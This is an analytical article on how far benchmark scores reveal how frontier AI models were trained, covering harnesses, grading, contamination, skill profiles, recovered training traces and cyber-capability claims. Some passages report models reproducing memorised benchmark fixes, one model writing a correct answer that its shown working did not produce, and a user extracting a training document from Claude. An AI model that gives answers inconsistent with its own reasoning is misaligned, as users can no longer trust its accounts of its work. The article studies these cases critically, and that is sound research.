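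The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Astra normally reasons in private before it acts. In the standard harness, as OpenAI described it in July, the software discards this reasoning after every action and drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters, so the model has to rely on recent moves and whatever notes it chose to write. The adapter keeps the reasoning and summarises a long history instead of dropping old messages. At the "none" setting there is presumably little reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so how it handles the history may matter just as much.

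OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the adapter's approach. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. Turning on the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that a test without these settings measures a product nobody uses. It adds in a footnote to Astra's launch page that the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

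This is a good argument for a customer who plans to use Codex. ARC Prize gives every model the same minimal interface so that it can compare models from different companies, and because it believes a truly general AI should cope with that interface. But even a shared interface can favour some models, since one trained to write good notes will lose less than one trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked some features. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels, which seems the right solution.

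OpenAI's comparison with its previous model, Sol, is harder to defend. Its launch page lists Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, but Sol was tested with the standard harness and Astra with a different one. OpenAI mentions Astra's harness in a footnote but doesn't say that Sol's was different. TNW, which had repeated the comparison, later gave the fair one, with both models on the standard harness, as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

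Readers could easily make the same mistake on ARC Prize's *Results* page, where one column lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 without mentioning harnesses. By November, the column also listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97%, so the test no longer separates the best models very well, at least in a favourable harness. Harnesses can also greatly affect the scores of other developers' models. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level.

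### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Two testers using the same harness can report very different scores for the same work if one gives partial credit and the other doesn't. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while the strict score counts only tasks with every checkpoint passed. An agent that fills in an expense claim perfectly but never submits it might pass 26 of 27 checkpoints, for a partial score of about 96% and a strict score of zero.

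OpenAI's launch page gives only partial scores, 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. Epoch AI charts only strict scores. Anthropic publishes both, as does Snorkel AI, a company that sells AI data, on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The table shows what each source reports for Claude Opus 5.

| Source | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Snorkel AI | 77.67% | 44.33% |
| OpenAI's launch page | 70.2% | Not given |

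Much of the disagreement probably comes from different versions of the test. OpenAI used a subset that works without the internet, and Anthropic made its own fixes to tasks and grading. Steel.dev, which tracks these scores, calls mixing releases "the main trap".

The choice of score can change which setting looks better. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5 has a higher partial score at extra-high effort than at high effort (73.11% against 68.92%) but a lower strict score (33.33% against 36.89%). The partial score is more sensitive to small improvements, but the strict score better indicates how often the agent can finish a job unsupervised, which is what a customer wants to know. On a set of legal tasks, Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the individual criteria but fully completed only 19.09% of the tasks.

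Strict scores can also be wrong, because automatic graders make mistakes. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The grader had rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of cases, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. If graders wrongly rejected work at the same rate on OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1's strict score of 41.7% would rise by about 6 points. The audit covered only runs marked as failures, so it doesn't measure how often graders accept bad work, which would inflate scores.

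### How certain is 61 out of 100?

In November, Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised each task five times, kept only its notes and code, and was then scored on ten new scenes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored episodes.

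A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n attempts, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.61 and n = 100, this comes to (0.629 ± 0.098) / 1.038, or about 51% to 70%.

That interval is too narrow for a claim about robot tasks in general, because the formula assumes 100 independent attempts. A model that can't open a particular door will probably fail in most of the ten scenes with that door. The scenes for each task also depend on the same practice notes, so one bad note could cause failures in all ten.

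Statisticians allow for this by replacing n with a smaller effective number of attempts,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how alike the results within a task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.3, which is only a guess, the 100 episodes would be worth about 27 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 42% to 77%. If nearly every task were all success or all failure, there would be only about ten independent results, and the interval would be about 32% to 84%. Anyone with the results for each task could estimate ρ instead of guessing. For a narrower interval, the firm would do better to add new tasks than more scenes of the same ten.

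The interval also doesn't cover the choice of harness, which is how the model is connected to the robot. In its own robot experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they drove the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A different harness could move Astra's score well outside any of these intervals.

### Why a better score doesn't identify the training

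Suppose the prediction about AutomationBench passes every check, and Astra does complete more business workflows than Sol. We would expect this result if OpenAI's targeted training worked, but also if OpenAI had done no such training and had instead improved the model's general ability to plan and catch its own mistakes. OpenAI changed the pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment training between the two models, so comparing the finished models measures the combined effect of all these changes.

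General improvement could plausibly explain Astra's nine-point gain on business workflows, because its scores rose much more on other tests. Its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the standard harness, and OpenAI reports a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on a test of scientific work in a terminal. On its launch page, OpenAI doesn't attribute either gain to targeted training.

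A disappointing score is just as ambiguous. Astra's lower rating on GDPval-AA v2 could mean that OpenAI skipped the professional training, or that the training taught Astra to finish quickly and the judges marked it down for that.

To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a version of Astra without the professional tasks and compare the two, which no one else could do. An independent tester can show that Astra completes more business workflows than Sol under stated conditions, but not that OpenAI's training for professional work is the reason.

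## Inferring the training from the model's behaviour

Outsiders can still look for signs of a model's training in how it behaves. A model may be unusually good at one kind of work compared with its general level, or it may give the right answer to a question that it failed to work out. These signs are evidence, but they usually fit more than one explanation.

### Five explanations for a higher score

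Suppose a new model completes more spreadsheet tasks than its predecessor. At least five things could explain the gain, and each would have other effects that an outsider can look for.

| Explanation | What should also happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model is larger or better in general | Scores rise about as much on unrelated tests |
| The developer trained it on spreadsheets | Scores rise more on spreadsheets than elsewhere, including on brand-new spreadsheet tests |
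| Skill carried over from other training, such as coding | Scores rise on both spreadsheets and coding |
| The new model had a better harness | The gain disappears when both models use the same harness |
| The training data contained the test questions (contamination) | The gain disappears on new questions of the same kind |

Several of these can be true at once. Spreadsheet training and carry-over from coding are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a model trained on both code and spreadsheets may show the same pattern of scores as one trained only on code whose coding skill carries over to spreadsheets.

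### Skill profiles

One method is to ask how well a model should do on a test, given its general ability, and then see whether it does better than that. In symbols,

actual score = expected score + remainder,

where the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

C is the model's general ability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI fits curves of this shape for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

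Here is an invented example, for a spreadsheet test with 100 tasks, a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 145 | 155 | +10 |
| Expected score | 38% | 62% | +24 points |
| Actual score | 40% | 75% | +35 points |
| Remainder | +2 points | +13 points | +11 points |

General improvement accounts for about 24 of the 35 points. The other 11 are specific to spreadsheets, as we would expect if the developer had trained for them. But with only 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the change is about 13 points, so those 11 points could be due to chance.

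The method also depends on measuring general ability with other tests. If the index includes the spreadsheet test, some of the spreadsheet gain will count as general ability and the remainder will be too small. The same thing happens when the index contains many tests of a skill the developer emphasized. Several of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data test programming, so a developer that trained hard on code would seem to have raised its model's general ability.

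Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied a related method to real models. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and similar in size, so it amounts to a measure of general ability.

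The second component gave high weights to tests of agentic work, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gave negative weights to video understanding (−0.35), a test of visual reasoning (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. This fits the general impression that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and Epoch AI concluded that the company seemed to be giving Claude this profile on purpose.

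That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data. Many models had no score on many tests. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which could make one developer's models look more alike than they are. The five models at the bottom of the scale were all OpenAI's, so the component could reflect OpenAI's work on images and maths as much as Anthropic's work on agents.

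The article also points out that scores on different tests may rise together either because of one underlying ability or because developers work on every skill separately at the same time. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds and notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both. In the contingent world, a skill profile would miss most of the targeted training, because a model trained for every skill would have no large remainder on any of them.

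Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a coding test predicts the ranking on a maths test almost as well as the ranking on another coding test. The report warns that some of these correlations are high only because the data span several years, and newer models beat much older ones at nearly everything.

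The size of a remainder also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on Epoch AI's index come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. A tester could choose a different curve and get a different expected score. A large remainder on several tests of the same skill is therefore more reliable than its exact size on any one test.

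#### A rough profile of Astra

Artificial Analysis's results for Astra and Sol allow a crude version of this check. Two of the tests are close to professional work and two are technical. A rise from 60% to 69% isn't equivalent to one from 27% to 36%, so it is better to compare changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
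| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 60% | 69% | +0.39 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 27% | 31% | +0.19 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 40% | 59% | +0.77 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 72% | 68% | −0.19 |

The average change is 0.29 for both the professional and the technical tests. On these numbers, Astra did not improve more at professional work than at programming, even though OpenAI claimed "targeted training" only for professional environments. Four tests with wide margins can't rule out that the training helped. OpenAI may also have trained Astra just as hard on terminal work without saying so, which would explain the equal averages.

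### Giving every model the same preparation

A developer can train for a test without seeing its questions. If the test is multiple-choice, for example, a model that has practised on thousands of other multiple-choice questions will have an advantage. Researchers call this training on the test task, and although it isn't cheating, it makes scores harder to compare.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much of the apparent progress between models came from this kind of practice. They took 56 base models (models that have had pretraining but no post-training), with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Then they fitted the equation

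accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The important number is θ, the advantage of the newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computing.

That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap on each test was half a point and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

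Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers used only older models and gave some of them the extra training. This created gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points, similar to those between old and new models. Giving the remaining models the extra training removed the gaps.

The other experiment helps to rule out contamination. It used two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (common sense). The researchers first scored the answer each model rated most likely, without listing the options, and the newer models had no significant advantage. When they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models were 12.0 and 11.4 points ahead. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were apparently better at multiple choice without knowing more.

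Equal preparation also removes most of the differences that a skill profile relies on. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks. A single number per model then explained nearly all the scores. So the differences between these models' skill profiles probably came largely from training. This supports using skill profiles to infer training, although it doesn't show whether a developer chose the differences deliberately.

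In principle, this method could distinguish between two explanations for Astra's lead on business workflows. If outsiders trained both Astra and Sol on the same set of business tasks and the lead disappeared, Sol had probably just lacked practice. If the lead remained, Astra was probably better in some more general way. But outsiders would need to be able to train both models, which is easiest when the weights are public.

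Another problem is that the results depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small maths model on four datasets in turn, using 1,000 examples from each. Its accuracy on the same maths test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

Researchers have proposed a method that needs almost no practice material. The model first does reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. It then practises on the test questions without the answers, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further on reasoning. Those versions had scored 27 points higher on average than the original model. After all the models had the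 same practice, the gap almost vanished.

The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model and kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, but that training on a strong model's outputs can add real ability.

Wang and Heckel's method is itself a form of training, however, so it may have taught the original model some reasoning as well as familiarizing it with the format. They checked for memorization by training the model on half of one test's questions and scoring it on the other half, and the results were nearly the same. This rules out memorized answers but not newly learned maths. Qwen2.5-Math was also already specialized in maths, so further maths training may have improved it less than it would another model.

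A developer that says it trained a model for accounting may have taught it accounting or only made it familiar with the form of accounting test questions. Either would make the claim true and raise the model's test scores. The difference matters to a buyer only if real accounting work looks different from the tests. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model as sold.

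Developers can also choose pretraining data that resembles a particular benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million web documents by how closely each resembles a benchmark example, then trains a classifier to predict the scores for the rest of the collection. The developer keeps the documents with the highest scores. Even those were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. A filter for copied test questions would probably not remove them, but selecting them deliberately would count as a training emphasis.

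### Looking for test questions in the training data

Contamination means that the model saw the test questions themselves during training. Someone who has the training data can search it for them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 agentic training tasks against 3,251 test items from benchmarks including AutomationBench and three versions of Terminal-Bench. The researchers looked for exact copies, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Such a search is practical for a few thousand tasks, but much harder for trillions of words of pretraining text.

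Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer to search the training data for test data and report any overlap. Zhang et al., in *Position*, looked at 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had reported the overlap or released the training data so others could measure it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives an unusually frank account of how the company tried to keep test questions out of the training data. Anthropic removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, or that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one. It also removed documents marked with a "canary", a distinctive string that test makers add so developers can filter the material out. Some questions from AIME, an American maths competition, still got into the training data in reworded form, along with official solutions.

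In an example published by Anthropic, Opus 4.5 was solving a probability question whose answer is the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. It arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but then wrote that the sum was 237, the correct answer.

Anthropic thinks this suggests memorization, and that is the most likely explanation, since it found AIME material in the training data. The example alone isn't conclusive. The model's numerator was too small by only one, and the correct fraction, 27,904/32,768, simplifies to 109/128, which gives 237. The model could conceivably have worked that out without writing it down. Anthropic reported a score of 92.77% on the 2025 exam and warned that contamination may have inflated it.

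### The correction about Claude Opus 4.5

In the same system card, the developer corrects its own statement about training for a test, which developers rarely do. In ARC-AGI-1, an older test related to the puzzle games described earlier, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Some puzzles are public, in a training set and a test set, but the official scores come from semi-private ones.

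Anthropic first wrote that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set. In a change log entry dated 24 November 2025, it corrected this to say it had trained on "a reshuffled train/test split" of the public training and test sets. This means someone had pooled the two sets and divided them again, so puzzles from the original test set could end up in the training data. Anthropic doesn't say how many did.

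It adds that all the reported numbers came from the semi-private set, on which it had not trained. This can't be entirely right for the original version of the card. According to the same entry, the original chart of ARC-AGI-1 results showed scores on the public test set, and Anthropic replaced it with a chart of semi-private scores. The corrected card doesn't have this problem. ARC Prize reported 80.0% for Opus 4.5 on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set.

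The correction therefore changes how to interpret the 80.0% score, but not the score itself. The model hadn't seen the puzzles it was scored on, but it had practised on more puzzles of the same kind than Anthropic first said. ARC-AGI-1 is supposed to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, and a model that has practised has an advantage over one that has never seen such puzzles. This is training on the test task, so to compare the score fairly with that of another company's model, a reader would need to know how much practice that model had.

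Anthropic also says that Opus 4.5 had no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2, where it beat Gemini 3 Pro (31.1%) and GPT-5.1 (17.6%). This result may not be evidence of general ability, because ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both use small coloured grids with a hidden rule, so practice on one probably helps with the other.

An outsider could have checked for a problem by comparing the model's scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. If the two sets were equally difficult, a much higher score on the public ones would have suggested that the model had trained on them. But the comparison wouldn't have revealed the reshuffling. The public learned of that only because Anthropic used the change log to report its own mistake. In the section on ARC-AGI, Anthropic now says that it trained on "the public dataset", and someone who read only that section wouldn't know that the dataset included the test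 set.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and for more than a year it was the standard test of agentic coding. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers select the sound tasks from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

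One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

These flaws helped detect contamination. A programmer who knows only the description should nearly always fail such a task, but one who has seen the official fix can pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from around version 4.1 of the software.

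If all 31 successes came from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to the score. By comparison, the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, so 6.2 points is probably near the upper limit of what memory added on these tasks. Contamination could also have helped GPT-5.2 with the ordinary tasks.

To see whether other models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the official fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to a rule for checking usernames, which it could hardly have guessed.

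GPT-5 had access to the official fixes and might have revealed one. To guard against this, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks, then reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI doesn't say what proportion of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't use the results to correct any model's score.

OpenAI had an interest in retiring the benchmark, because a competitor had done well on it. The 80.9% record OpenAI cites matches the score Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.5. But OpenAI also published damaging evidence about its own model, and its examples from the other companies' models are convincing. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

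None of this shows that a developer deliberately trained on the test, since the bugs and their fixes are in public code that developers collect for pretraining. But contamination would raise a model's score on this bug-fixing test above its general level, and an outsider who saw the large gap might conclude that the developer had concentrated on bug-fixing. Testing the model on newer or private programming tasks would help check this. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its method found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

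### Traces of the training itself

Outsiders sometimes find more direct evidence of a model's training than a suspicious score. In three recent cases, they recovered a phrase, a document and a name that came from the training.

#### Odd tokens in gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training text as mostly English, "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". OpenAI didn't publish the text, but anyone can examine the weights.

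GPT-oss stores a list of numbers for each of the roughly 200,000 tokens it can read. Training text changes the numbers for the tokens it contains, while a standard training rule gradually shrinks all of them. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* measured the overall size of each list and found about 936 tokens with very small numbers, which had probably never appeared in training. Among the tokens with the largest numbers, it found some strange ones, including Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites.

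OpenAI's GPT-5 uses nearly the same tokens, so the analysis also tested it and four other OpenAI models, asking each to translate 50 of the strange Chinese tokens four times. The models consistently recognized some of the phrases and consistently failed on others. A model receives each of these phrases as a single token, without the separate characters, so it can learn the phrase's meaning only from training text that contains that token. A correct translation is therefore good evidence that the training text contained the phrase.

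How well a model does on a phrase is poor evidence of where the phrase came from. The models did better on phrases that appear more often on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.448. That may be because OpenAI trained on code from GitHub, where some files list spam phrases to block, or because phrases that are common on GitHub are also common elsewhere.

The weights contain a weaker hint about what the training emphasised. Among ordinary English tokens, some of the largest numbers belong to words such as "code", "logic" and "accordingly". The analysis suggests that reinforcement learning on code may have come last in training, or that training makes especially large changes to words used in reasoning. Both explanations fit OpenAI's stated focus on coding, but neither indicates how much of the training was devoted to it. The method proved that OpenAI's models had seen certain unusual phrases, which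 is almost no evidence of what skills OpenAI wanted them to learn.

#### The character document in Claude 4.5 Opus

Shortly after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, user Richard Weiss noticed that the model kept mentioning a "soul_overview" when he asked about its instructions. He got it to write out a long text about Claude's character and values. According to Willison, Weiss regenerated one response ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthesis. The text appeared to come from training rather than from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model at the start of each conversation.

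Models often invent convincing documents, but the repetition made it less likely that this one was invented. A second user's copy was further evidence, because parts of it matched Weiss's word for word even though the conversation had started differently. Weiss acknowledged that he couldn't strictly rule out a "consistent hallucination", since a model might invent the same thing every time.

Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that "we did train Claude on it". She added that the recovered versions were largely faithful but not always accurate, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*. In January 2026, Anthropic published a full document, which it calls Claude's constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's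 new constitution*, puts it at more than 35,000 tokens, while Weiss had described the recovered text as 10,000 or more, so the published text can't be used to check the recovered one word for word.

Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence of a deliberate choice. Anthropic wrote the document to train Claude and used it in supervised learning, so Claude's character was a training emphasis. In the original Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic had said only that it aimed for a "helpful, honest, and harmless assistant". The recovered text doesn't show how much of the training used the document or how much the document changed Claude's behaviour.

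The method probably won't work as well for skills. A model can recite a document it has seen many times in similar form, but reinforcement learning on spreadsheet tasks leaves no such text, because every attempt is different.

#### The base of Composer 2

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying which model it had started from. A developer known as Fynn intercepted the tool's internet traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Cursor confirmed the connection within hours and that one of its founders called the omission a mistake.

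Fynn's evidence was the model's internal name, not its behaviour. A company can call a model anything internally, so the name was a strong clue but not proof until Cursor confirmed it. Moonshot's Kimi account also confirmed that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 with permission, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing for its own training as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5. Cursor later described that training in a paper, so readers don't have to infer its purpose from the model's behaviour. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* summarizes the method as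 further pretraining on a large amount of code, followed by reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's harness.

Knowing the base model also helps outsiders estimate how much of Composer 2's coding skill came from Cursor's training. They can compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, much as they can compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with K3. If Composer 2 is far ahead on new programming tasks and about level on everything else, that would be good evidence that Cursor's emphasis on coding worked.

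## Checking a claim that a skill was not trained

Recovering a phrase or document from a model is good evidence that its training included it, but failing to recover one is almost no evidence that the training left it out, because most training leaves no trace an outsider could recognize. Claims that something was not trained, or was removed from training, are therefore the hardest to check from outside. Test scores can't settle them, since a model that scores high may have learned the skill from other training, and one that scores low may have been trained unsuccessfully. In 2026, Anthropic and Moonshot both made such claims about hacking, and Moonshot offered better evidence.

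### What Anthropic claims about Opus 5

Anthropic words its claim about Claude Opus 5's cyber training in three ways. At the front of the system card, it calls the model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". In the chapter on hacking, it says the model "is not optimized for cyber capability" and that the company "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks". The last version is the strongest, because deliberately training on even one batch of security exercises would make it false. "Not optimized" could still be true after a fair amount of such training, as long as Anthropic hadn't tried to get the best possible result.

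None of the three versions rules out security material in the general training data. An article about a software flaw isn't a task, and Anthropic could have collected thousands of such articles along with the rest of the web.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 against an older model, Opus 4.8, and a stronger one, Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure the model itself rather than what a customer would get.

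| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| ExploitBench, share of milestones reached | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

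An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the software should prevent. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws that already have fixes, so some of the 99 exploits must target the same flaw. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each flaw in each of two versions of the test, or 410 attempts per model. Opus 5 succeeded in about 24% of its attempts, Mythos 5 in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 0.5%.

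CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can carry out a long simulated operation. Anthropic used only nine of the benchmark's challenges, too few to establish that the nine-point gain over Opus 4.8 is real.

A jump from 2 full exploits to 99 can happen without special training, because an exploit takes many steps and all of them have to work. Suppose there are ten steps (an invented number) and the model's success rate on each one rises from 78% to 94%. Its chance of completing the exploit then rises from 8% to 54%, much like the rise on the Firefox test, though each step improved by only 16 points. The ExploitBench results fit this pattern, since the share of milestones reached less than doubled while the number of full exploits rose about fiftyfold.

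From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the odds of success rose about 28-fold on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, compared with 11-fold on the Firefox test. Steep gains are therefore not limited to hacking, and the table is no reason to think that Anthropic's statement is false.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

Anthropic gave early versions of Opus 5 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and printed AISI's findings word for word in the card. AISI tested them on three simulated computer networks, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5.

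On a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. The 95% Wilson interval is about 49% to 94%, so ten attempts are too few to tell whether Opus 5 is as good as Mythos 5 or noticeably worse. No model has completed the second network, which has some basic defences. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. On the third, an industrial control system, Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5 but didn't finish. Only an earlier model, Mythos Preview, has finished it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

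Anthropic puts Opus 5 clearly below Mythos 5, while AISI puts them about level. Both may be right, because they measured different things. Mythos 5 has its largest lead in writing exploits. AISI builds its networks around weaknesses common in real organizations, such as outdated software, and a model may get through those networks more by persistence and planning than by original exploits. The final version of Opus 5 may also differ a little from the versions AISI tested.

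AISI limits its conclusion to attacks on small, weakly secured company networks that the attacker has already entered. AISI uses simulated networks with no human defenders and gives the model a starting point and a goal. It tested what Opus 5 could do and had no reason to examine how the model had learned to do it, which is what the training claim is about.

### Where the skill could have come from

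At least three explanations fit these results, and more than one may be true. Anthropic's explanation is transfer, meaning that general improvements in areas such as coding and agentic work carried over to hacking. The OSS-Fuzz results give this some support, because Opus 5 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, while writing an exploit is further from a programmer's usual work. Anthropic's published extracts show that it trained Opus 5 on agentic coding, and a model that had learned to hack mainly by learning to program would probably be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

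A model might be weak at a skill because it is smaller or less capable overall, rather than because its developer avoided training the skill. In *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, Mowshowitz attributes Opus 5's weakness in hacking partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training, but also suggests that Mythos has the advantages of a bigger model. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to compare two models of the same size, with and without that training.

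The skill could also have come from security material in the general data. Public code collections include security fixes, and programmers write about security holes at length. If Opus 5 learned from this material, Anthropic's statement would still be true, because the company hadn't selected the material to teach that skill.

The remaining possibility is that Anthropic uses "deliberately" or "cybersecurity tasks" in a narrow sense. Elsewhere in the card, it describes finding bugs in code as a core part of secure software development, and it lets all customers use Opus 5 to look for security flaws in source code. A company with this view could train a model to find such flaws and call it software engineering training. Nothing in the card shows that Anthropic did this, but its statement doesn't clearly rule it out.

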